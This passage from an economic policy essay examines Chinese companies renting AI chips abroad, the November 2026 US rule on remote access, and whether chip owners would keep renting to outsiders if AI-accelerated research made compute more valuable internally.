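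Smuggling was a third route and may have supplied more chips than renting did. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a server is shipped and China records where it was made, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive.

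*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Selling remote access was not in itself an export under the bureau's old opinions, but shipping restricted chips into China without a licence was illegal. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips as well, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These remain suspicions, and they give little indication of how much computing Megaspeed's customers rented.

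### How much Chinese companies rented

The 23% estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites it along with a projection that the share could reach 32% by 2027. She adds that South-East Asia accounts for two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand. On these figures, about 15% of China's computing power in 2026 came from machines rented in that region.

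Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about a million, excluding smuggled chips. If those million made up the 77% of China's computing power that was not rented, the rented 23% would be roughly 300,000. The two estimates cover different dates, and the Institute may count smuggled chips in its total, so the true number could easily be twice as large. SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic alone in June. Renting abroad gave Chinese companies a lot of computing power, but hardly enough to match the leading American developers.

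Estimates based on data centre buildings are less certain. Garcia Herrero notes that there is no public data on how much data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia serves Chinese firms. From known owners and tenants, she calculates that 32% of live capacity in the four countries is linked to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45%. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the four-country figure would be 63%.

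These percentages cover data centres of all kinds, including ones without advanced AI chips, so the 32% can't be read as a share of AI chips. About 84% of the region's capacity is in colocation sites, whose owners lease out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. A Chinese tenant there may be renting floor space for ordinary servers, or it may be using Nvidia chips that belong to someone else.

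The best-documented customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to Garcia Herrero, the two largest China-linked data centre operators in the region, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of its ten biggest operators, and their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly to finance data centres in South-East Asia. That was 64% of the loan, so the total was about $29.5 billion.

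### Training or inference?

Chinese companies had reasons to use the rented chips for both training and inference. Garcia Herrero says they needed the chips to compete with American companies in training AI models, and expects training capacity to be China's main loss under the new rule. Chinese companies could also lease computing power in South-East Asia to users around the world. ByteDance also has a use for AI chips in choosing videos for TikTok users.

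Chinese chips were a poor substitute for foreign ones in training. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. A developer would therefore need 2.2 to 4 of them to match one H100, not counting the extra work of connecting so many chips. China also can't make enough of them, because AI chip designers compete with phone and car companies for manufacturing capacity at SMIC, the country's main advanced chip manufacturer.

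But an estimate of what China will lose doesn't show what ran on each machine. Cloud providers don't normally look at their customers' work, so even they may have had only a rough idea of the split between training and inference.

### The November rule

The bureau published the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations, which requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

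The bureau set the limit at 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, the measure used in earlier chip rules, added up over all the chips involved. It will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. A licence is also needed if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips arrive, and the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer has to apply for it.

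An operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips between its own connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked, even if only by a digital link, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

Data-centre operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance qualifies. A start-up with no Chinese parent whose founders have moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore is harder to classify. It may fall outside the licence requirement, though a cautious data-centre operator might still turn it away.

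The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it considers them less dangerous. The exemption could spare some of the largest Chinese internet companies much disruption. It seems to cover TikTok's choice of videos, but not a chatbot from the same company.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the SemiAnalysis article, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat gives operators a strong reason to comply if they hope to buy Nvidia's next chips, but less reason if they already have all the chips they want.

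A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The bureau considers chips unusually likely to be diverted to China from these countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. A university in Kuala Lumpur or a new cloud company in São Paulo will therefore find it harder to buy chips, while Amazon and Microsoft can keep buying them for their data centres there. Small renters in these five countries may come to depend more on the American hyperscalers.

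The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chips made abroad, by adding checks on factories that make chips for designers in China and the five newly restricted countries.

### What does the limit count?

The limit applies only to the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies. A site with 20,000 H100s that rents 100 of them to a Chinese start-up and the rest to European companies is well below the limit.

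It is less clear whether the bureau adds together the computing power used by different Chinese customers. Its explanatory text refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" based in a restricted country and in another to computing power for "companies" based there. Wiley Rein follows the singular wording, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

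Suppose a data centre in Johor rents eight H100s to each of 100 unrelated Chinese start-ups. Each start-up is far below the limit, but their combined 800 H100s exceed it, so the data centre needs a licence if the limit applies to all Chinese customers together rather than to each one. The bureau's concern about evasion is a reason to add them together, since a large company could otherwise spread its rental among several subsidiaries. But the bureau could also prevent that by treating each corporate group as one customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the question in public comments, which the bureau will accept until 19 January 2027. Until the bureau answers, a careful operator will probably add its Chinese customers together.

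The limit covers inference as well as training. The bureau's summary emphasises training, but its fuller explanation refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. The limit is set as a quantity of computing power and exempts only recommender systems. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to answer customers' questions is therefore covered, just like one that rents them to train a model.

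Buying tokens is a harder case, because the customer never controls a chip. The bureau's phrase "direct or indirect access" might cover a Chinese company that buys enormous numbers of tokens from a foreign provider, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a customer who buys $10,000 worth.

### From TPP to chips and dollars

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

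1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832.

A data centre can provide roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,832) before it needs a licence. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. The costs below are for a month of 730 hours, at rents from autumn 2026.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 760 | $2.88 | $1.6 million |
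| H200 | 15,832 | 760 | $6.53 | $3.6 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | $6.94 | $1.7 million |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 system | 40,000 | 300 | n/a | n/a |

The H200 costs much more because it has more memory, which TPP does not measure. This is a weakness of TPP for inference, since memory often limits how fast a chip produces tokens. A Chinese customer that wants the most inference within the limit should pay extra for chips with better memory relative to their TPP.

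760 H100s is very little compute for a frontier developer. At their full rated speed, they would need five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years for 10²⁶, and real training runs are slower. Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

The same 760 chips could still process about 131 billion tokens a day at the illustrative speed used earlier, 2,000 tokens a second each. That is enough for 650,000 attempts at a hard mathematics problem, at 200,000 tokens each, or 2.6 million everyday requests of 50,000 tokens. A Chinese company could therefore use a lot of compute on a few difficult problems without a licence, but it couldn't run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people this way.

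### What small renters can still do

A Chinese research group that rents one machine with eight H100s uses about 1% of the limit. A start-up that spends $3 million over a year at $2.88 per chip-hour can keep 119 H100s running, or 16% of the limit. Neither needs a licence, as long as its cloud provider doesn't have many other Chinese customers.

The limit is harder to apply to customers who rent many chips briefly. At $2.88 an hour each, 760 H100s cost only about $2,200 for one hour, and someone who wants thousands of independent attempts at a problem may prefer to run them all at once. The limit measures how much computing power a customer has at one time, whereas the reporting thresholds proposed for cloud customers count the operations performed over time. Taken literally, the limit could catch a customer with a very small budget who rents a very large cluster for an afternoon. In practice,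 few providers would offer such a rental, and the customer can rent a tenth as many chips for ten times as long.

Small customers may suffer more from their providers' caution. The limit applies to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so the data centre has to know which customers are Chinese. Checking the ownership of a company that wants one machine for a weekend may cost more than the provider would earn from it. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. Some providers may find it simpler to refuse all Chinese customers, even though the rule allows small rentals.

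### The case for and against the rule

The US government argues that an export control achieves little if the buyer can use the same chip over the internet. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipments. It fears that advanced models could help a hostile state design weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. None of these uses requires the chips to be in China, so on this argument it made little sense to treat renting differently from buying.

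Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to China partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. The November rule supports this argument, since the United States could restrict rentals in Malaysia with three days' notice but has no comparable control over the chips already in Chinese data centres. However, a government can use this power fully only once. Chinese companies that have lost their rented chips have more reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers, and American providers and officials will then know less about what those companies are doing.

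The costs also fall on companies and banks outside China. According to Garcia Herrero, South-East Asian banks have provided 31% of the syndicated loans for data centres in the region since 2023, while Chinese banks have provided 12%. Some of those data centres depend on Chinese tenants for most of their revenue. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling them, but buyers may now offer less.

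The law firm Morrison Foerster says several of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to resent it if the bureau now treated those rentals as violations.

The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen to the bureau. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal can't have been the only cause, because the rule had been long awaited, and The Information's *Commerce Department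 Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests the department also hoped to answer its critics. Huang had returned to the job by early December.

### Can the United States enforce it?

Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a broker in a third country, and the broker might rent from a data centre that had never heard of the developer. The rule covers indirect access, but the exporter needs a licence only if it knows where the computing power will end up. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't avoid the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs, though an investigator still has to find those signs.

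The exemption for recommender systems is also difficult to enforce. A customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, and the provider can normally see only how busy the chips are. If the bureau wants to verify how customers use them, it will have to require inspections or logs.

A customer could also spread its work across separate companies' data centres. Ten unconnected sites with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 for about $15.8 million a month, and none would reach the limit. This would be nearly useless for training one large model, but it could work quite well for inference. If the customer's own software balanced the work between the sites, though, the bureau might decide that they were linked.

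This may be why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, thinks Chinese AI companies may move their training to China and run inference abroad. The rule does not exempt inference, so the prediction makes sense only if the companies can get licences for it or keep each site small.

Another gap is in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers in other countries, so it seems not to cover a chip that never leaves the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, could give the bureau the power to close this gap.

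The bureau has threatened import restrictions and tougher chip export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the Malaysian and Singaporean governments a reason to watch their data centres, but they also want the investment. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January. China could use its control of rare earths and other critical minerals to demand easier licences.

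### The first weeks

Suppliers seem to have reacted faster than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

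SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At $2.88 an hour, that would rent 100,000 H100s for five years. But delayed business may return once the bureau grants licences, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the business is paused or lost. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, and whether American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

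If Chinese customers leave, some of the chips they rent will become available to other customers. This could prolong the fall in rents, which had begun before the bureau published the rule. A small company in Europe, for example, might pay less to rent chips in 2027 as a result.

Until November, the market worked for Chinese companies largely as Coase's argument predicts. They couldn't own the chips they wanted, but they could afford to rent them from willing owners in other countries. The spring shortage hurt small renters most, whereas the November rule hurts large ones most. A research group in Shanghai can still lawfully rent eight H100s in Malaysia, while ByteDance, backed by a loan of nearly $30 billion, may have to ask Washington for permission to rent 800.

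## Would owners stop renting out chips if AI progress sped up sharply?

An owner rents out a chip when a tenant pays more than the chip would earn inside the company. If AI can do AI research, an hour of computing that helps build the next model may become worth more to a leading company than any customer will pay. Small renters would then lose access just when computing became most useful. By late 2026, research at Anthropic had probably sped up considerably, yet some owners were still looking for tenants. A gradual speed-up would hurt small renters mainly through higher prices, but in a sudden one, some could lose access within days.

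### Internal value and outside demand

In the keep-or-rent model, an owner of 100,000 chips keeps 45,000 and rents out the rest at $11 an hour. Suppose faster AI progress multiplies the value of all the owner's own work by *g* and the market rent by *h*. The owner now keeps chips until

*g*(20 − 0.0002*q*) = 11*h*,

and rents out the remaining 55,000 × *h*/*g*.

| Value of the owner's own work | Rent per hour | Chips kept | Chips rented out |
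|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $11 | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| Doubled | $11 | 72,500 | 27,500 |
| Doubled | $22 | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten times as high | $11 | 94,500 | 5,500 |
| Ten times as high | $110 | 45,000 | 55,000 |

The owner rents out fewer chips only when their value for its own use grows faster than the rent outsiders will pay. If that value doubles and the rent stays the same, the owner rents out half as many chips, but if the rent doubles too, it rents out the same number as before.

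The market never closes completely in this version, because the last few chips had almost no use inside the company, and even a tenfold increase would leave their value there very low. AI research may be different, since a company could use extra chips to run more copies of an AI researcher. Suppose progress adds $10 an hour to the value of every chip instead of doubling it. Either change raises the average value of the 100,000 chips from $10 to $20, but with the flat increase the owner keeps 95,000 and rents out only 5,000. How many chips owners would still rent out therefore depends heavily on how soon extra research compute stops helping.

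Rent would also rise if many owners withdrew chips at once. Suppose the 100,000 chips now make up the whole market, and each extra dollar of rent reduces outside demand by 5,000 chips. If internal value doubles, the rent rises to $14.67 and owners rent out about 36,700 chips. A university with an $11,000 grant then gets 750 hours instead of 1,000. If outside demand doubles as well, owners rent out 55,000 chips, as they did before, but the rent rises to $22 and the university gets only 500 hours. A renter with a fixed budget is therefore worse off in this second case, even though owners haven't withdrawn any chips.

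Chips could become worth more to their owner than tenants would pay if the owner's AI models were much better at research than any model the tenants could run. But some tenants are AI developers too, and they may also want more chips for research. Anthropic and OpenAI own few chips, so they would rent more if their research became more valuable. They could then outbid small actors, who would lose access to chips even if owners kept renting them out.

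### Has research compute become more valuable?

The most detailed evidence on research speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

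The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations beyond access and tokens.

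METR measured the pace of progress, not what a chip is worth to Anthropic. One way to connect the two is a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.

*L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute for running experiments. When labour becomes more productive, there are more good ideas to test on each extra chip.

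It is uncertain how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests about a tenfold increase. She reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve two or three times as fast, because AI hasn't sped up the growth of training compute. Software research also needs experiments, so labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times, and somewhat more to keep up the pace as the easy ideas run out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

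If labour became ten times as productive, an extra chip would add 10^0.55 ≈ 3.55 times as much progress as before. If this multiplier applied to all the owner's own work and the rent stayed at $11, the owner in the model would keep about 84,500 chips and rent out 15,500. If labour became only twice as productive, the multiplier would be 1.46, and the owner would still rent out about 37,600.

Tadepalli also concludes from the formula that, if compute costs the same per chip however much a company buys, the company should increase its research compute in proportion to its gain in effective labour. A company with ten times the effective labour would want ten times the research compute. On this view, part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI comes from the extra compute, and AI's share falls from 80% to about 44%.

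But compute probably doesn't cost the same per chip. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that a company must either buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a developer whose researchers sped up tenfold in one year would be short of chips unless it cut other uses.

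### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic already gives most of its compute to research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). This split alone doesn't show that research is crowding customers out, because Anthropic may have been meeting all the demand at its prices.

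AI-driven research took only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one July week, twice as much as safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research used two-thirds of all Anthropic's compute, AI-driven research used about 8% of the total. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by September, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development. If Claude came to lead most of that work, the compute it needs for research could grow several-fold, and Anthropic would have to find the chips to supply it.

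The evidence from Google matters more for the rental market because Google owns many AI chips and rents out a large share of them. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). Google DeepMind credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. This suggests that compute was valuable inside Google even without much research help from AI.

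In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, although people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

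Both accounts can be true. AI may do much of the work, but only enough to offset the problems getting harder, so that progress continues at its old pace. Someone can also call AI a major factor in an interview without having measured its effect.

So far, demand from renters seems to have kept up with the value of the chips to their owners. Rents rose during the winter when Anthropic's progress probably accelerated, and SpaceX responded by renting out more chips. In November, when METR published its findings, long leases were becoming cheaper and start-ups were trying to sublet servers. There was no general sign of owners taking chips back for research, although a large increase in the supply of chips could hide some withdrawal.

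### What an owner controls under any contract

A tenant with a contract still depends on the owner for everything the contract doesn't settle. Contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee every event or describe each one precisely enough for a court. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined ownership as having the "residual rights of control", meaning the right to decide how to use an asset in all cases the contract doesn't cover.

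Grossman and Hart showed that these rights affect what people invest beforehand. Suppose a start-up spends $500,000 adapting its software to a provider's unusual chips, and the change would save it $800,000 next year if it could renew at the same rent. Once the start-up has spent the money, the provider can ask for a higher rent. If they split the saving evenly, the start-up gets $400,000 and is $100,000 worse off than if it hadn't adapted the software. A start-up that expects this won't invest, even though the work would produce a net gain of $300,000.

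If the start-up owned the chips, it would keep the whole saving. But the provider would have less reason to invest in improving the site, because the start-up could keep part of the gain. Grossman and Hart therefore saw ownership as a trade-off, in which control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

In a speed-up, the most important differences between renting and owning chips would be in renewal, expansion and priority. A start-up with a one-year contract can use its 64 chips until the year ends, but the provider decides whether it gets another year or another 64 chips. If a power failure shuts down half the site, the provider may also decide whose machines come back first. A tenant can bargain for an option to renew at a fixed price, but providers will charge more for it if they too expect chips to become more valuable.

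Large renters could lose capacity too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone has a right to end. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. Its short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in one quarter, about half of its third-quarter compute spending. SpaceX supplies much of this short-term compute and will be able to give 90 days' notice to end the arrangement from early 2027, before most of the conditional capacity is due to arrive.

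An owner could also break a contract and pay damages, so a standard contract would give renters weak protection if chips became several times as valuable. Suppose a start-up rents an eight-chip machine for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour, or about $165,000 in total. If each chip becomes worth $10 an hour more to the owner than the rent, taking the machine back for a year gains the owner about $700,000. Standard cloud terms limit the provider's liability to about a year's payments, so the owner could pay the start-up that much and still gain about $535,000. However, a court might set the limit aside for a deliberate breach, and the owner's other tenants would notice the breach.

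During the contract, a renter such as Anthropic also decides what runs on the chips, and it can switch them from serving customers to research where the contract allows. A customer who pays Anthropic per token usually has no claim on any particular chip, so that customer is the easiest to refuse if both the chip owner and Anthropic would rather use the capacity themselves.

### Governments can redirect capacity

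Governments can override the choices of both owners and tenants. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. This wording is probably broad enough to cover rented computing. The Act protects companies from damages if obeying such an order makes them break another contract, so a displaced tenant might get no compensation from its provider.

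President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in 2020 to make General Motors prioritise ventilators, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large AI training runs. Neither used it to take chips from the customers renting them. In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the White House considers using it to give lagging companies' data centres to the leading AI developer.

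Other governments have emergency powers too. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property. A renter's access to chips may therefore depend on the laws of both the country where the chips are and the owner's home country. The American rule on remote access took effect three days after publication, so a government can act far faster than anyone can build a data centre.

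Governments could also use these powers to protect small users, by reserving some capacity for hospitals, universities or security researchers. But if officials believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide a conflict, they would be more likely to give the chips to a leading developer or the military.

### Why owners might keep renting

Competition limits what a single owner can achieve by withdrawing its chips from the rental market. Suppose a company that supplies 11,000 of the 55,000 rented chips in the example market takes them all back, and the other owners rent out as many as before. The rent rises from $11 to $13.20, which hurts tenants but is far from shutting down the market. The other owners earn 20% more per chip, which gives them a good reason to add capacity.

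This protection weakens if the companies that want chips for research come to control most of them. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers hold most of the supply, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Until then, they can grow by outbidding other users.

Indebted neoclouds would keep renting out chips during a speed-up because they need the income to make their loan payments. But they might not rent to small actors such as universities, since renting every machine to OpenAI for five years could satisfy their lenders better.

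Long contracts have a similar limitation. They prevent an owner from taking chips back cheaply, but leading developers hold the biggest contracts. A small renter with a year left on its contract has some time to prepare, but one waiting for another company's contract to expire may find that the company has renewed it.

Revenue is probably a stronger reason to keep serving customers. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute bill was nearly $10 billion, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. If a third of the compute served customers and the rest went to research, moving half of the customer compute to research would give Anthropic 25% more research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, software would improve about 11% faster, since 1.25^0.45 ≈ 1.11.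 But if revenue also fell by half, Anthropic would lose about $8.6 billion a quarter, an amount equal to most of its compute bill.

A company that stopped renting out its chips would soon need other money to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) observes that the largest AI companies are planning data centres that cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they can raise themselves. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes revenue as part of a cycle in which better models bring in money for more compute. Cutting off customers would break that cycle. By Todd's figures, the revenue of frontier AI companies excluding Google's Gemini grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

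This argument is weaker for Google and Meta, which can pay for research with advertising. It also depends on the company having to pay its bills for years. If investors believed that six more months of research would produce an enormously valuable system, they might fund those months even with no customers. Small actors worry most about this kind of speed-up, and it is also when companies would have the least need to serve customers.

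A slower pace of research would have the opposite effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its compute figures would probably shift if developers coordinated a slowdown. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours limits on research compute. If governments imposed such limits, developers would have more chips left for customers, unless they ordered fewer.

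### Renting out chips but keeping the best models

A company can keep renting out all its chips and still keep its best reasoning from outsiders by not releasing its strongest model. Tenants could run whatever other models they can get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is much harder to see without them. Wildeford also says the companies use their AI with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do, a rough estimate that may be far too high or too low for a particular task.

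A better model can be worth more than many chips. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, it costs about $3,900 to have a 95% chance of solving the problem with a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and $39 with one that succeeds once in 100. If a company keeps the better model to itself, tenants using the weaker public model need a hundred times as much computing to get the same answer. If the public model can't produce a correct solution at all, no number of chips will be enough.

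Withholding a model is also easier than withdrawing chips. The company gives up possible sales, but it usually breaks no contract, because customers have no right to an unreleased model. Outsiders also may not notice, because they can't easily tell how far ahead the company's internal models are, whereas rental prices give some warning when chips become scarce. Anthropic has proposed independent evaluators inside the company and regular figures on how it allocates compute. These would help, although the redactions in METR's assessment show how much might stay secret.

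Companies have good reasons to delay releasing a model, such as testing for dangerous abilities or arranging access for people who defend computer networks. They also want to stop rivals from training on the model's output. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps a new model private, partly because the model is dangerous and partly so the company can concentrate on its own research. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which motive matters more.

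An unreleased AI model can also lead a company to keep more chips. If the AI model makes each chip twice as productive for the company but tenants can't use it, the chip's value to the company doubles while the rent stays the same. In that case, the owner in the economic model keeps 72,500 chips. Selling access to the AI model would let outsiders benefit from the same improvement and raise what they would pay. Open-weight models offer such benefits to anyone who rents chips, so good ones help keep the rental market open.

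### Who would lose access first?

If AI progress sped up suddenly, the value of research compute would rise several-fold within months, too quickly for anyone to build many new data centres. A renter's access would then depend on how quickly the provider could end the rental agreement. If progress sped up gradually over several years, manufacturers could supply more chips, and a renter's budget would matter more than the notice period in its agreement.

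| Actor | Sudden speed-up | Gradual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Renter of spot machines | Can lose them within minutes | Pays more and suffers more interruptions |
| Customer paying per token | May face tighter limits within days | Probably keeps access, but gets the best models late |
| University renting on demand | May find no machines for its next project | Gets fewer hours from the same grant |
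| Start-up with a one-year contract | Usually keeps its machines until the contract ends | Pays more at each renewal |
| Developer with long contracts | Loses mainly what the owner can end on short notice | Outbids most other renters |
| University with its own cluster | Keeps its machines unless the government takes them | Keeps ageing machines |

Paying per token and renting chips carry different risks. A developer that sells access to its own model can lower customers' limits in an afternoon and use the chips for research. Someone running an open-weight model on a neocloud's reserved machines would probably keep working for longer, because the neocloud has no comparable research and has to honour the contract. For a small actor that fears a sudden speed-up, a reservation may be worth the extra cost, although the open-weight model may be weaker.

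Buying tokens looks safer if AI progress speeds up gradually. The customer doesn't have to guess how many chips it will need in two years, and it benefits when better software produces more tokens from each chip. It can also switch providers if one tightens its limits. The main danger is that all providers save their best models for internal use or a few large customers.

In either case, owning a small cluster protects a university from owners refusing to rent to it, but not from falling behind. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a cluster that stayed the same size ended the year with a third of its earlier share.
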